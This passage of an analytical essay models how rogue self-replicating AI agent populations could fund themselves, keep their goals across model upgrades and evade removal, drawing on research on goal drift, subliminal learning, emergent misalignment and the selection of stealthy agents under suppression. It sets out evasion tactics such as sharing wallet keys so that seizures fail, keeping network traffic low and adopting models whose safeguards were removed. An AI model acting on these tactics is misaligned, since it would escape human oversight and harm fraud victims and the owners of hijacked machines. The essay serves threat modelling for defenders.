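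*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) allowed for this by pricing entire benchmark runs. It multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest market price, and found that the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI took a similar approach in September 2026, using five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, they estimate that the cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. They warn that three years of data don't support an exact figure, and that developers may train models specifically to do well on such tests.

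*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses a price index, similar to those a statistics office would publish, to track the average list price per token of all the text and code models on sale, adjusted for their capability. The index fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a plausible range of 10% to 59%. The list prices of individual models fell by only about 7% a year. The savings came with new models, which offered more capability at a similar price. Half of the total fall came in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026.

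Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task and concluded that the data do not establish a decline. This is weak evidence against the 13-fold estimate, because Zhu had token counts from only one period, July or August 2026, and had to apply them to every earlier month. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's study. The per-token figures don't contradict the larger falls either, since the cheapest adequate model can become far cheaper while the average model on sale improves slowly.

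### The price a particular agent pays

An agent with a fixed line of work, such as writing fraudulent emails, needs only a model that is good enough for that work. The 5- to 13-fold estimates suit it best because they are based on a user who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. Ordinary customers rarely do that, but an agent that has to pay its own bills might. In one of Emberson and Roodman's examples, an OpenAI model released in early 2025 answered doctoral-level science questions to a given standard for $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for $0.0004 per question.

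Prices fall fastest for new abilities. On average across the five benchmarks, the cost of a given score fell 66% a quarter just after a model first reached it, but only 32% a quarter two years later. Sustained for a year, those rates would cut the cost about 75-fold and less than fivefold, respectively. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern on GPQA Diamond, a science test, where prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest. The cost of petty fraud that an old, cheap model can already handle would therefore fall slowly, while the cost of a skilled intrusion might fall steeply within a year of the first model able to carry one out.

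An agent that keeps the same model benefits much less. If it buys tokens from a commercial provider, the 7% figure applies, and a bill of $1,000 a month would still be about $800 after three years. If it runs an open-weight model on a rented GPU, its costs depend on the rental price and on how efficiently its software uses the hardware. Some of the fall in commercial prices comes from providers accepting thinner profit margins, which wouldn't help this agent.

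Gundlach and colleagues tried to exclude the effect of margins by looking only at open-weight models, whose hosts compete on price. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices and attributed the remaining improvement, about threefold a year, to better algorithms. Agents would have to install newer models or software to benefit from it. A large rise in K therefore requires the population to change models, as a rise in capability does.

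Costs rise, however, for an agent that needs the strongest model available. The price of running the best models on these benchmarks rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, because the models became larger and produced longer reasoning. If defenders blocked everything that weaker models could do, the agents would have to pay those prices. If income stayed the same, even a threefold rise would cut K from 10,000 to about 3,300 in a year.

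Researchers disagree about how much of AI's progress depends on such spending. Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast when they held the cost of running the test fixed, though the effect was much smaller in mathematics and software engineering. An analysis by the AI safety group Redwood Research found that progress was just as fast at a fixed cost, but it fixed the AI's cost as a fraction of what a person would cost for the same task, so the budget grew as the tasks got longer. Redwood's method fits a rogue agent better if longer jobs bring in more money, because the agent would still profit from spending $500 on inference for an intrusion that yields $50,000.

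### Hijacked computers

An agent on a hijacked machine pays no rent, so the ratio of income to cost doesn't limit how many such agents can exist. Their number depends on how many suitable machines they can break into and keep. Falling token prices don't directly change that number, although smaller and more efficient models would let agents use machines that are too weak today.

Anthropic estimated that two million cheap television boxes would match only about 40 H100s, an earlier generation of high-end data-centre GPU. That fleet would be the size of Kimwolf, a real botnet that infected more than two million devices at its peak. According to Tom's Hardware, it could host about 133,000 copies of Gemma4-26B-A4B if every 15 devices jointly ran one, as in Anthropic's test.

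At the measured speed of 0.39 tokens a second, each copy would produce about a million tokens a month. If an H100 rents for $1 to $2 an hour, the price Air and colleagues gave for a single GPU, the fleet's computing would be worth roughly $30,000 to $60,000 a month, or two or three cents per device. This population would have less than a hundredth of the computing power of 10,000 agents on rented GPUs, though somebody who counted its 133,000 copies might think it 13 times as dangerous.

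The estimate could be too high or too low. The boxes in the test shared a local network, and devices scattered across the internet would exchange data more slowly. But a real population could include better hardware and wouldn't need to put part of a model on every device. Ordinary code could also do the routine work and call a model only when something unexpected happened. If that cut each agent's token use by 99%, the same 40 GPUs' worth of computing would support a hundred times as much activity.

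A better model of the same size would improve the agents' decisions, but the agents would still run slowly because hardware is scarce. This matters for jobs with a deadline, such as moving stolen money before a bank freezes it.

Agents that wanted computing power would gain more by breaking into a data centre, where a few servers could match two million television boxes. In remarks reported by Cybernews, Anthropic's researchers describe three forms that replication might take: a slow "digital slime mold" on insecure devices, a capable hacking model that spreads rapidly through data centres, and a model that scams people out of computing credits. The owner of an expensive GPU is more likely to notice its misuse than the owner of a $55 television box, so the agents may have to choose between computing power and concealment. Defenders would therefore remove much more of a population's capacity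 by guarding the relatively few places with powerful hardware than by cleaning up the same number of household devices.

### Savings

K depends on income, but savings let a population live beyond its income for a while, and they buy more inference as prices fall. Suppose 1,000 agents cost $1 million a month to run and have $6 million in reserve. If defenders cut off all their income, the reserve lasts six months. If running costs fell tenfold, the same reserve would last 60 months, or pay for 10,000 agents for six months.

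This also gives a population a reason to wait. If the cost of a given level of performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, $6 million that pays for 6,000 agent-months today would pay for 78,000 a year from now. Defenders who saw a small population with little visible activity could not tell from its size how many agents it could afford to launch.

Suppression can increase saving if it stops agents from spending their money on growth. Suppose a shortage of safe places to run keeps a population at 1,000 agents, and each has $100 a month left after paying its running costs and for replacements. Together they save $100,000 a month, or $6 million in five years. If the monthly running cost then drops from $1,000 to $100 per agent, while earnings and the number of agents stay the same, each agent has $1,000 a month left and the population saves another $6 million in six months.

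How much of this money survives depends on how the agents hold it. If each agent holds its own savings and defenders seize them whenever they shut it down, a removal rate of 0.45 would remove 45% of the population's savings every month. Agents that put aside a total of $1 million a month could then never accumulate more than about $2.2 million. But an agent could keep savings in cryptocurrency and give the others copies of the private key, the secret number that authorises payments. Defenders could then shut down 999 of 1,000 agents, and the last one would still have access to all of those savings.

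Investigators can still seize cryptocurrency if they find the key, or freeze it if it passes through an exchange or another company that obeys court orders. Nobody seems to have published figures on how often this would work against money that an AI agent held by itself. Money that investigators can't reach is useful only if somebody will accept it, so identity checks by companies that rent out computing power could leave the agents unable to spend it on computing power. Wealth is therefore a less lasting advantage than a downloaded model. The agents use it up by spending it, and defenders have some chance of seizing or blocking it, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of machines have already copied.

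### Whether cheap agents can still earn

All these examples assume that agents go on earning roughly as much as before when inference gets cheaper. That is doubtful because everyone else can buy the same cheap inference. Suppose an agent charges $1 for a translation that costs it 10 cents to produce. Its customer could get the same translation from a commercial provider for 10 cents, so the agent will struggle to charge much more than that. If inference then becomes ten times cheaper, the going rate falls to about a cent. The agent's costs and its pay per translation have both fallen tenfold, so K rises only if customers order more translations.

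Rogue agents would also face heavy competition. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, October 2025) estimated that OpenAI alone had enough computing power for tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. A year later, Epoch AI wrote that the data centres and chips being built in the current boom could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports a survey of 1,106 employed American adults in which one in five said AI now does work they once gave to a coworker or contractor. Such customers already accept work done by AI, but they can get it from a known company and have little need for an anonymous freelancer.

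Competition would hurt a suppressed population more than its lawful rivals, because the population has to keep paying for replacements. With a set-up cost of $1,000 and a removal rate of 0.45, replacements add $450 a month to the cost of each unit. Once inference costs $100 a month, each rogue agent has to earn $550 to maintain the population, while a lawful agent breaks even at $100. If competition drives pay down towards $100, rogue agents that live by honest work die out, even though their inference has become cheaper. Agents on stolen hardware could charge less, but they would still have to replace the machines they lose.

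There is little direct evidence of what agents can earn unaided. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Publications* listed a test in which six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. An agent can still earn money by selling work below that standard to buyers who don't need better. But the result suggests that even the strongest closed models can't yet count on a skilled professional's income, and a hidden population would usually have to use weaker models.

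The objection applies much less to theft. A fraud that takes $500 from its victim brings in $500 whether its messages cost a dollar or a cent to write. Cheaper inference can even increase what thieves can earn, because it makes victims with less money worth pursuing. If an attempt costs $1 and one in a thousand succeeds, the average theft has to bring in more than $1,000 to be profitable. At 10 cents an attempt, it only has to bring in more than $100. K could then rise by more than it would from the fall in costs alone.

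However, thieves also compete with each other. Human criminals can use the same models, and a victim who has lost everything to one fraud has no money left to steal. People who receive hundreds of fraudulent messages may stop answering them, and banks can use cheap inference to screen payments. The example in which competition halves income is therefore plausible, but no measurement supports that figure.

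If cheap lawful labour makes honest work unprofitable for rogue agents, those that remain will tend to be the ones that steal money or computing power. Competition could then shrink the population while increasing the average harm each agent does.

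## Whether a rogue agent can keep its goals on a new model

A rogue agent has to change its base model to become much more capable and to benefit from most of the fall in inference prices. The new model will have learned different tendencies in training. An agent that has spent a year stealing money to pay for more copies might load its files onto a newly released model that refuses to steal, or that steals but makes no copies. The escalation argument requires the population to take up each gain in capability, and it might not do so if this happened often.

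### Where an agent's goals are kept

An agent's goal here is an outcome it works towards across many situations, whether or not it experiences anything. The model's weights hold tendencies from training, such as following instructions or refusing to commit fraud. The agent's software also sends the model instructions at every step, which might be to earn money and spread. Its memory files record past actions, plans and accounts. Its tools can also carry a goal, since a script that spends every spare dollar on servers keeps doing so whichever model is running.

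Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, describe an agent as a model, an external state (its persona, memories and standing rules) and a way of presenting tasks. Changing the model leaves the other two parts the same. The agent's goals survive the change if they are entirely in the external state and every model acts on that state in the same way.

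Whether an agent is still the same agent after a change of model depends on the definition. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) defines an agent as the identity, memory and code that persist when someone replaces the model. By that definition, an agent that keeps its name, accounts and unfinished work is the same agent even if it starts giving its money away. Kang and colleagues use a stricter test. They run the old agent twice to see how much its behaviour varies by chance, then check whether behaviour with the new model differs by more than that. A test of goals has to include situations where the goal conflicts with something else, because agents with different goals can act alike when they don't have to choose.

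An agent could respond to a better model in four ways.

| Response | What it preserves | What could still change the goals | Gain in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the old model | Everything | Drift during long tasks | None from the release |
| Move its files to the new model | Instructions, memory, tools | The new model's own tendencies | Full |
| Train the new model further | Files and some trained behaviour | Side effects of the training | Most, if training does no damage |
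| Hire the new model for single jobs | Everything that makes the decisions | Misleading answers | Partial |

### Staying on the old model

Even an agent that never changes models can drift from its goal. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had agents manage a simulated stock portfolio. They told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, then used news stories and emails to pressure it towards the opposite goal. The drift score measured how much less of its budget the agent put into stocks serving the assigned goal than it did in a run without pressure. If the agent put in 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score was 0.2.

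Average scores across four models, with 20 runs each, ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions. More emphatic instructions reduced the drift considerably. The best agent stuck to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

Newer models keep to their goals better under pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test with models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and every newer model kept to its goal for 30 simulated quarters, apart from minor fluctuations. A rogue agent on a recent model could therefore probably keep a simple goal through a long task, but these simulations don't show whether it would keep one through months of work and repeated copying.

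### Moving the instructions and memory

Many agents, including the popular open-source agent OpenClaw, consist of a few text files and freely available software that sends requests to whichever model the user chooses. The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 kilobytes, while the weights of GLM-5.2 take up about 20 million times as much. Some writers on AI safety call an agent that spreads by copying these files a personality self-replicator. It doesn't need to obtain a model's weights, and it can switch to a new model by changing a setting.

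In online discussions of this threat, some people argued that no single provider could shut down an agent that could switch providers or fall back on an open-weight model. Others replied in early 2026 that open-weight models were still poor at long tasks, so the few companies with good enough models could block most such agents. That reply is weaker now that Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, has copied itself between servers in Palisade's tests.

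Copying the files preserves a goal only if the new model acts on them. Kang and colleagues tested this with GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, three open-weight models from different developers. They gave each model the same persona, a workplace assistant that never breaks the rules, and the same three memories of resisting pressure to cut corners. The assistant then faced 96 scenarios in 12 regulated fields. Some included a deadline, a manager's demand or a claim that the rule was pointless.

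Across 5,760 runs, some changes of model altered the agent's decisions significantly and others did not. The persona and memories greatly improved compliance on one model but made little difference on the other two. Yet every model, when asked beforehand, predicted that it would comply fully. A rogue agent that asked a new model whether it would pursue the old goals could therefore be misled by the answer.

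The experiment may understate how hard continuity would be for a rogue agent. The persona was meant to follow rules, which developers also train their models to do, whereas instructions to steal would go against that training. On the other hand, a successor from the same developer might behave more like the old model than the three models in the experiment behaved like one another.

A long history of actions may preserve behaviour better than a short persona description. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) swapped the memories and conversation histories of two agents in a simulated social world, while each kept its own persona. The agents then described what they were about to do in 88 passages, and all 88 resembled the agent whose memories they carried more closely than the agent whose persona they had.

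Menon and colleagues found a similar effect when the model changed. They let GPT-4o-mini drift from its goal for 30 quarters, then had a newer model continue from its history for 10 more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, although both had resisted the same pressure when they started fresh. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the goal in the instructions. A rogue agent's record of past thefts might therefore lead some new models to continue stealing even if instructions alone would not, but those models might also continue the old agent's mistakes.

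How well a memory works after a model upgrade also depends on its format. Kang and colleagues cite an experiment by Goyal and Ray in which memories with a fixed structure worked reliably after an upgrade, while compressed notes in ordinary language shifted accuracy by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the direction of the change.

An agent can also lose its persona through a software fault. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes "Paul", a personal assistant running on Claude Opus 4.5 that suddenly began to refer to Paul as somebody else. The software had sent the persona instructions when the session started but not when it resumed. Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault in 40 sessions, then ran routine automated checks, and 37 of the sessions went wrong. None went wrong among 20 sessions in which the software sent the instructions every time.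 Many of the agents identified themselves as Claude, the model's default identity.

Sending the instructions again restored Paul in all 10 sessions that tested this. Without them, agents sometimes resumed ordinary conversation, but only 1 of 18 such agents still spoke as Paul when asked who was talking. No model changed in this experiment, but the results suggest that a rogue agent on a new model could fall back on that model's defaults whenever its instructions went missing, and that its messages might not reveal the change.

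### Training the new model

An agent with enough computing power could fine-tune the new model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) to behave more like the old one. Research on two side effects of fine-tuning suggests how well this might work.

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls and have it write sequences of numbers. They discard any output that refers to owls and use the rest to fine-tune a "student", which is another copy of the same original model. The student then tends to choose owls as its favourite animal.

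Cloud and colleagues found that teacher and student had to share a base model for traits to pass this way. Without that requirement, a rogue agent could transfer goals it couldn't describe to any model. Blank and colleagues explain the requirement by showing that the teacher's preference acts as a shift in a particular direction within the model's internal activity. Number sequences carry traces of that shift, but other models represent the same concept differently, so the traces don't produce the same preference in them. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) did find transfer between different base models, but it was weak.

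Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is within one base model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that restricts how the weights can change. They also found that the effect depends on context. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the system instructions used in training, but in 13% without them, close to the original model's 9%. Feng and colleagues dispute the attribution to LoRA. When they trained a student on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats, it chose cats 87% of the time after the most restricted fine-tuning and 3% after unrestricted fine-tuning. But with 500,000 sequences, unrestricted fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

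These results suggest that hidden transfer of a rogue agent's goals is plausible between versions of one base model but unreliable when the agent moves to an unrelated release. Most of the experiments used simple preferences, such as a favourite animal. A plan to earn money and avoid detection is far more complex, and Feng and colleagues say it remains an open question which complex behaviours can transfer this way.

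The agent could instead use examples that show the desired behaviour openly. A different model can learn from these because the lesson is in the content, not in traces specific to one model. But training on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour outside that task. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also became misaligned on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models after narrow fine-tuning in medicine, finance and sport. On 168 questions outside those subjects, 27% to 35% of their answers were misaligned.

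An agent that trained a new model to commit one kind of fraud might therefore get a successor that is harmful in other ways, which would not amount to passing on its goals. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models and 13 sets of training examples, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning helps predict its alignment afterwards. The same training could then have different results on each new release.

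*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and mainly in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Stopping the training early usually avoided it while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task. The smaller models that a hidden agent can run might therefore be easier to train without side effects. But Domingues and colleagues warn that measured rates depend heavily on the questions and the judge, so a study that doesn't find emergent misalignment doesn't rule it out.

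### Hiring the new model as a tool

A rogue agent could keep making decisions with its old model and send the new model only single jobs, such as finding a flaw in a program. It would keep its goals but gain less from the new model, because the old one would still have to choose the jobs, describe them and judge the answers. In Anthropic's tests, the small models could ask a larger model for help but failed to use it effectively. A commercial provider could also notice the requests and close the account.

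When a rogue agent delegates longer jobs to a new model, the new model makes more of the decisions. An agent that asks for one piece of code can check whether the code runs. If it asks the new model to manage its money for a month, it hands over many choices that it may not understand, and the new model's tendencies matter almost as much as if the agent were running on that model.

### Salib's argument that an AI would avoid upgrading

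AI safety researchers have usually assumed that an AI would improve itself if it could, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts it this way: "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will." Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AIs able to do so would have good reasons not to. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, takes the standard reasons for people to worry about advanced AI and applies them to an AI considering a stronger successor:

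1. Any level of ability can go with almost any goal, so a stronger successor need not share the original's goals.
2. Resources and survival help with most goals, so a successor with different goals would have reason to compete with the original or disable it.
3. Giving a successor the right goals is about as hard for an AI as it is for people.
4. An AI skilled enough to improve itself would recognise this danger.
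5. AIs that recognised it could cooperate to hold back, even if each might gain by moving first.

Such an AI would wait until it had learned to align its successor. Salib says talk of an AI's fears and goals can be read as metaphor, since the argument depends only on the AI acting as if it had them.

The third premise needs the most support, because an AI might seem able to copy its own goals. Salib imagines an AI rewarded in training for producing paper clips. It learned to value bending metal into clips, which usually earned the reward. If it trains a successor with the same reward, the successor may discover that casting clips is faster and learn to value casting instead. The successor would make more clips, but not by the bending that the original values. Even an exact copy could become a rival if each AI cares only about the metal it bends itself.

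To support the fourth premise, Salib compares three abilities: recognising the danger, improving an AI and aligning one. He argues that they will probably emerge in that order, because each seems to require much of the previous one. Most people can understand the danger, few can advance AI research and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that AI progress would stall at about human ability if the AIs could influence it.

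Salib considers an AI that builds its successor, but a rogue agent would usually download one. Downloading takes much less skill than AI research, so an agent might be able to upgrade before it could recognise the risk. Salib points out that language models could already explain the risk in 2024. However, an agent that can explain a risk when asked won't necessarily consider it before changing a setting.

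The third premise also applies differently to a rogue agent, which has no control over how developers trained the new model. This makes a mismatch more likely. But the agent can put its goals in the new model's instructions and test the model before giving it any money. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that such a test would have to examine how the model behaves under pressure, because its statements are a poor guide to its behavior.

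Some readers of Salib's argument have questioned whether AIs would try to preserve their goals. An agent told to make as many copies as possible might count any successor as a success if it received the same instructions. Others have suggested that the first AIs to improve themselves would be those that didn't care about keeping their values.

Waiting is also less attractive for an agent under suppression, so Salib's argument is weaker for it than for an AI that can wait safely. At the removal rate of 0.45 a month used earlier, a single unit has about a 1 in 200 chance of surviving a year. If a better model would let it survive much longer, switching could serve its goals better than staying on the old model, even with only a 50% chance of keeping those goals.

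A few agents adopting a new model would be enough for most of the population to end up on it, though caution among the rest would delay the change. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 agents refuse a new model that raises the growth rate, r, from 0.50 to 0.60, and 100 adopt it. If the removal rate stays at 0.45 and all the agents share a carrying capacity of 100,000, those on the new model would become the majority in a little over four years. If the new model raised r to 0.90, this would take about 13 months.

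Salib's fifth premise is that AIs could prevent this by coordinating. He suggests that they might show one another their code, or predict one another's choices because they are copies, and that only a few would be capable of self-improvement at first. But a rogue population could consist of thousands of agents, launched by different people, that hide from outsiders and compete for the same servers. Any agreement would also have to cover agents launched later.

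A mistaken upgrade would be hard to undo because, as Salib notes in a shorter version of his argument, a successor with different goals would want to keep them. An agent that kept its old model running as a check might still correct the mistake, but only if the old model could overrule the new one. Salib's argument therefore gives some agents a reason to be cautious, but it is a weak basis for expecting a whole population to stay on old models.

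### How far better-aligned releases help

If developers train new models to refuse harmful tasks more reliably, a rogue agent may not benefit from upgrading. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs (62%). Suppose a new model would raise r to 0.60 but refuses 62% of attempts to add units. The actual growth rate would then be about 0.23, below the removal rate of 0.45, and agents relying on the model would die out.

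That protection lasts only as long as the model keeps refusing. Once somebody publishes a version of an open-weight model without its safeguards, other people and agents can download it. On a version that never refused, r would be 0.60 again. Refusals also vary between releases. The newer Qwen3.6-27B refused in only 11 of 59 runs. Better alignment in open models is therefore more likely to delay a rogue population's gains than to prevent them. It helps more with closed models, as long as the weights remain secret and the provider can monitor how customers use the models.

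### Escalation without continuity of goals

A population can become more capable even if no agent ever changes its model. Suppose people launch 500 new agents a month, through carelessness or malice, none of which can add others. With a removal rate of 0.45 a month, about 1,100 would be running at any time. If the people switched to a stronger model, about 93% of the agents would be running on it six months later. A population would also become more capable if self-replicating agents on the old model died out while others, newly launched on the stronger one, multiplied.

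This would satisfy the escalation argument's premise that the population takes up each gain, whether or not the goals of earlier agents survived. Those goals could disappear quite quickly as agents upgrade. If each change of model had an independent 90% chance of preserving a goal, only about 35% of lineages would still have it after ten changes, though all of them would have the tenth model's capabilities. Defenders who had learned that the old agents mostly committed petty fraud could not assume that the new ones would do the same.

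Without continuity, new agents might have to start without the old agents' money, contacts and knowledge of which machines are vulnerable. That would slow the escalation, but agents can inherit these things without sharing goals. A new rogue agent that found an old one's wallet keys and notes could use both for its own purpose, much as agents on a different model reused the key material left behind in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI.

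## How suppression selects for stealth and capability

Suppression can leave a rogue population of mostly quiet agents, because defenders catch conspicuous ones sooner. The remaining agents might be harder to suppress, much as the bacteria that survive an antibiotic can be resistant to it.

Biologists call this process natural selection. It requires that members of a population vary, that their offspring inherit the differences, and that the differences affect how long members survive or how many offspring they leave.

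Variation is the least certain of the three for software, because computers normally copy files without errors. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* describes simple software agents that change only through mutation, but the mutations are part of a simulation. Rogue agents would vary because different people would launch them with different instructions and base models, and because agents can rewrite their own files. Michael Bailey, a botnet researcher at Georgia Tech, told Engadget that conventional worms can change both their signature and their behaviour, and that an AI botnet would have to retrain its models to do the same. That seems too strict, because changing an agent's instructions or tools can also change its behaviour.

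Inheritance is close to perfect when an agent copies all its files and keeps the same model, but weaker when the copy runs on a different model. In *persona self replication experiment*, a post on LessWrong, a persona with access to fine-tuning services and help from a stronger model reproduced itself on an unmodified GPT-4o, and somewhat less faithfully on Llama-70B.

Some agents are more likely to survive than others when their behavior affects their chance of removal. According to Tom's Hardware, a model split across many household devices would generate heavy network traffic, which would make it very easy to detect. Agents that used the network less would probably last longer, though they might also work and spread more slowly.

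### Adaptation without selection

Agents can also adapt by learning, without any of them being eliminated. In Anthropic's notes experiment, copies of a small model got better at setting up models on new hardware by reading what earlier copies had written. The Toronto worm adapted within a single run. Guan and colleagues designed it to work out a new attack for each machine it reached, whereas patching a few known weaknesses could stop an older worm such as WannaCry.

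Learning to avoid removal is harder than learning to install software. A failed installation usually leaves an error message, which an agent can copy into its notes. An agent that defenders have shut down can't record what gave it away, so the others can only guess. Selection still works without this information, because agents with safer habits last longer whether or not any agent knows why. But if an agent guesses correctly, it can tell agents that aren't its descendants, and the habit could spread much faster than through selection alone.

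### A loud variant and a quiet one

Suppose a population contains a loud variant and a quiet one. While resources are plentiful, the loud variant adds 60% to its numbers each month and defenders remove 55%, so it grows by 5% a month. The quiet variant adds only 30% because caution slows it down, but defenders remove just 10%, so it grows by 20% a month.

The ratio of quiet to loud agents grows at the difference between those rates, 0.15 a month. If 1% of the agents are quiet at first, the ratio is 1 to 99, and it reaches 1 to 1 after

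t = ln(99) / 0.15 ≈ 31 months

Without suppression the loud variant would win, because it multiplies twice as fast. The quiet variant's share would halve about every 2.3 months.

Suppose defenders concentrate on the loud agents and raise the removal rate for that variant to 0.70. The loud variant then shrinks by 0.10 a month, the difference between the two variants' growth rates doubles to 0.30, and half the agents are quiet after only 15 months. A population of 10,000 agents would fall to about 4,000 in the first 13 months, which would look like success. By the 23rd month it would be back above 10,000, with about nine in ten agents quiet.

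The table compares this policy with one that raises removal of both variants by the same amount.

| Removal of loud agents | Removal of quiet agents | Months until half are quiet | Loud agents after 30 months | Quiet agents after 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 31 | 44,400 | 40,300 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 15 | 490 | 40,300 |
| 0.70 | 0.25 | 31 | 490 | 450 |

Targeting loud agents speeds up the quiet variant's takeover of the population, but only by removing loud agents, not by adding quiet ones. Measures that affect both variants, such as repairing vulnerable machines or checking the identity of everyone who rents a server, don't speed up the takeover, and they leave far fewer agents of either kind.

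Targeted removal looks worse when both variants draw on the same limited resources. If those resources can sustain 100,000 agents, the loud variant alone would settle at about 8,300 and the quiet one alone at about 66,700. The variant with the higher ratio of growth to removal eventually displaces the other. That ratio is 3 for quiet agents, so they displace loud agents once defenders remove more than 20% of the loud ones a month. Removing loud agents faster than that lowers the total population for a while, but it still ends up at about 66,700. Raising the removal of quiet agents from 10% to 20% a month would halve that final population.

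All these rates are invented, and the result depends on how much growth an agent gives up to stay hidden. If quiet agents added only 0.12 units a month, they would grow more slowly than the loud ones did at the original removal rates, and selection would favor the loud agents.

### Vaccines that keep infected hosts alive

The best-known experiments on whether protection can favour more dangerous opponents come from poultry farming. They test a theory that Gandon, Mackinnon, Nee and Read published in 2001 about leaky vaccines, which protect a host from illness but still let the pathogen spread. Because a leaky vaccine keeps the host alive, a strain that would otherwise kill too quickly to spread can circulate. *The Need for Evolutionarily Rational Disease Interventions* explains that a vaccine that blocks transmission has no such effect, because a strain that infects a vaccinated host cannot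 spread to others.

*Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens* (Read, Baigent and colleagues, 2015) tested the theory on Marek's disease virus, a herpesvirus that causes tumours in chickens. The researchers infected groups of 20 vaccinated or unvaccinated birds with one of five strains. The mildest strain killed 60% of unvaccinated birds over two months. The two deadliest killed every unvaccinated bird within 10 days, before the birds had shed much virus. Vaccinated birds shed less virus at any one time but lived far longer, so in total they shed several orders of magnitude more of the deadliest strain.

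In another experiment, 10 infected birds shared an enclosure with 10 healthy, unvaccinated ones. Unvaccinated birds carrying either of the two deadliest strains infected none of their companions, but vaccinated birds carrying those strains infected every companion, and all the companions died. A slightly less deadly strain, which took six days longer to kill all its unvaccinated hosts, spread to every companion whether or not the infected birds were vaccinated.

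These results show that vaccination can keep very deadly strains in circulation but, as Read and colleagues acknowledge, not that it produced those strains. Farmers introduced the first vaccine in 1970, but *The industrialization of farming may be driving virulence evolution* traces the shift towards deadlier disease to the early 1960s, when farms began to keep large flocks in crowded conditions. Chickens raised for meat also now live half as long as they used to, so killing them early reduces a virus's spread less than it once did. *Livestock disease resilience* notes that the virus repeatedly became more virulent soon after new vaccines came out, but says direct evidence that vaccines caused this is still lacking.

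Leaky vaccines can also protect birds that never received them. Bailey, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Pathogen transmission from vaccinated hosts can cause dose-dependent reduction in virulence*, placed infected birds, some vaccinated and some not, with unvaccinated birds for two days. Nearly all the exposed birds caught the virus in both cases. But only 53% of those infected by vaccinated birds developed visible disease, compared with 98% of those infected by unvaccinated birds, probably because vaccinated birds passed on a smaller dose. The two experiments are compatible, because this one used a less deadly strain that could spread without vaccination. A leaky vaccine can reduce the harm from strains that already circulate while allowing deadlier ones to spread.

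Bull and Antia (2022), in *Which ‘imperfect vaccines’ encourage the evolution of higher virulence?*, doubt that the result applies widely. People have used some vaccines for almost a century without any major rise in the virulence of the diseases they target, though whooping cough may be a minor exception. One likely reason is that many human infections kill only about one patient in a thousand. Death then barely limits their spread, so a vaccine that keeps patients alive gives a deadlier strain almost no advantage. Chicken sheds are unusual because the birds are crowded, nearly all are vaccinated, and the virus remains infectious in dust after its host has died. Even so, Bull and Antia say they cannot fully explain why Marek's disease became so much worse when human diseases did not.

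Shutting down a rogue agent's unit ends the infection, which a leaky vaccine does not do. A measure that limits the damage but leaves the agent running would be closer to a leaky vaccine. An example is a bank that refunds fraud victims without tracing the thief. In the earlier comparison, a destructive agent that added one unit a month lost out to a quiet one that left 1.8 successors. If refunds led fewer victims to complain, and the destructive agent therefore lasted two months instead of one, it would leave two successors and have the advantage. Refunds would still help the victims, but the bank would also need to investigate.

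### Resistance to drugs and insecticides

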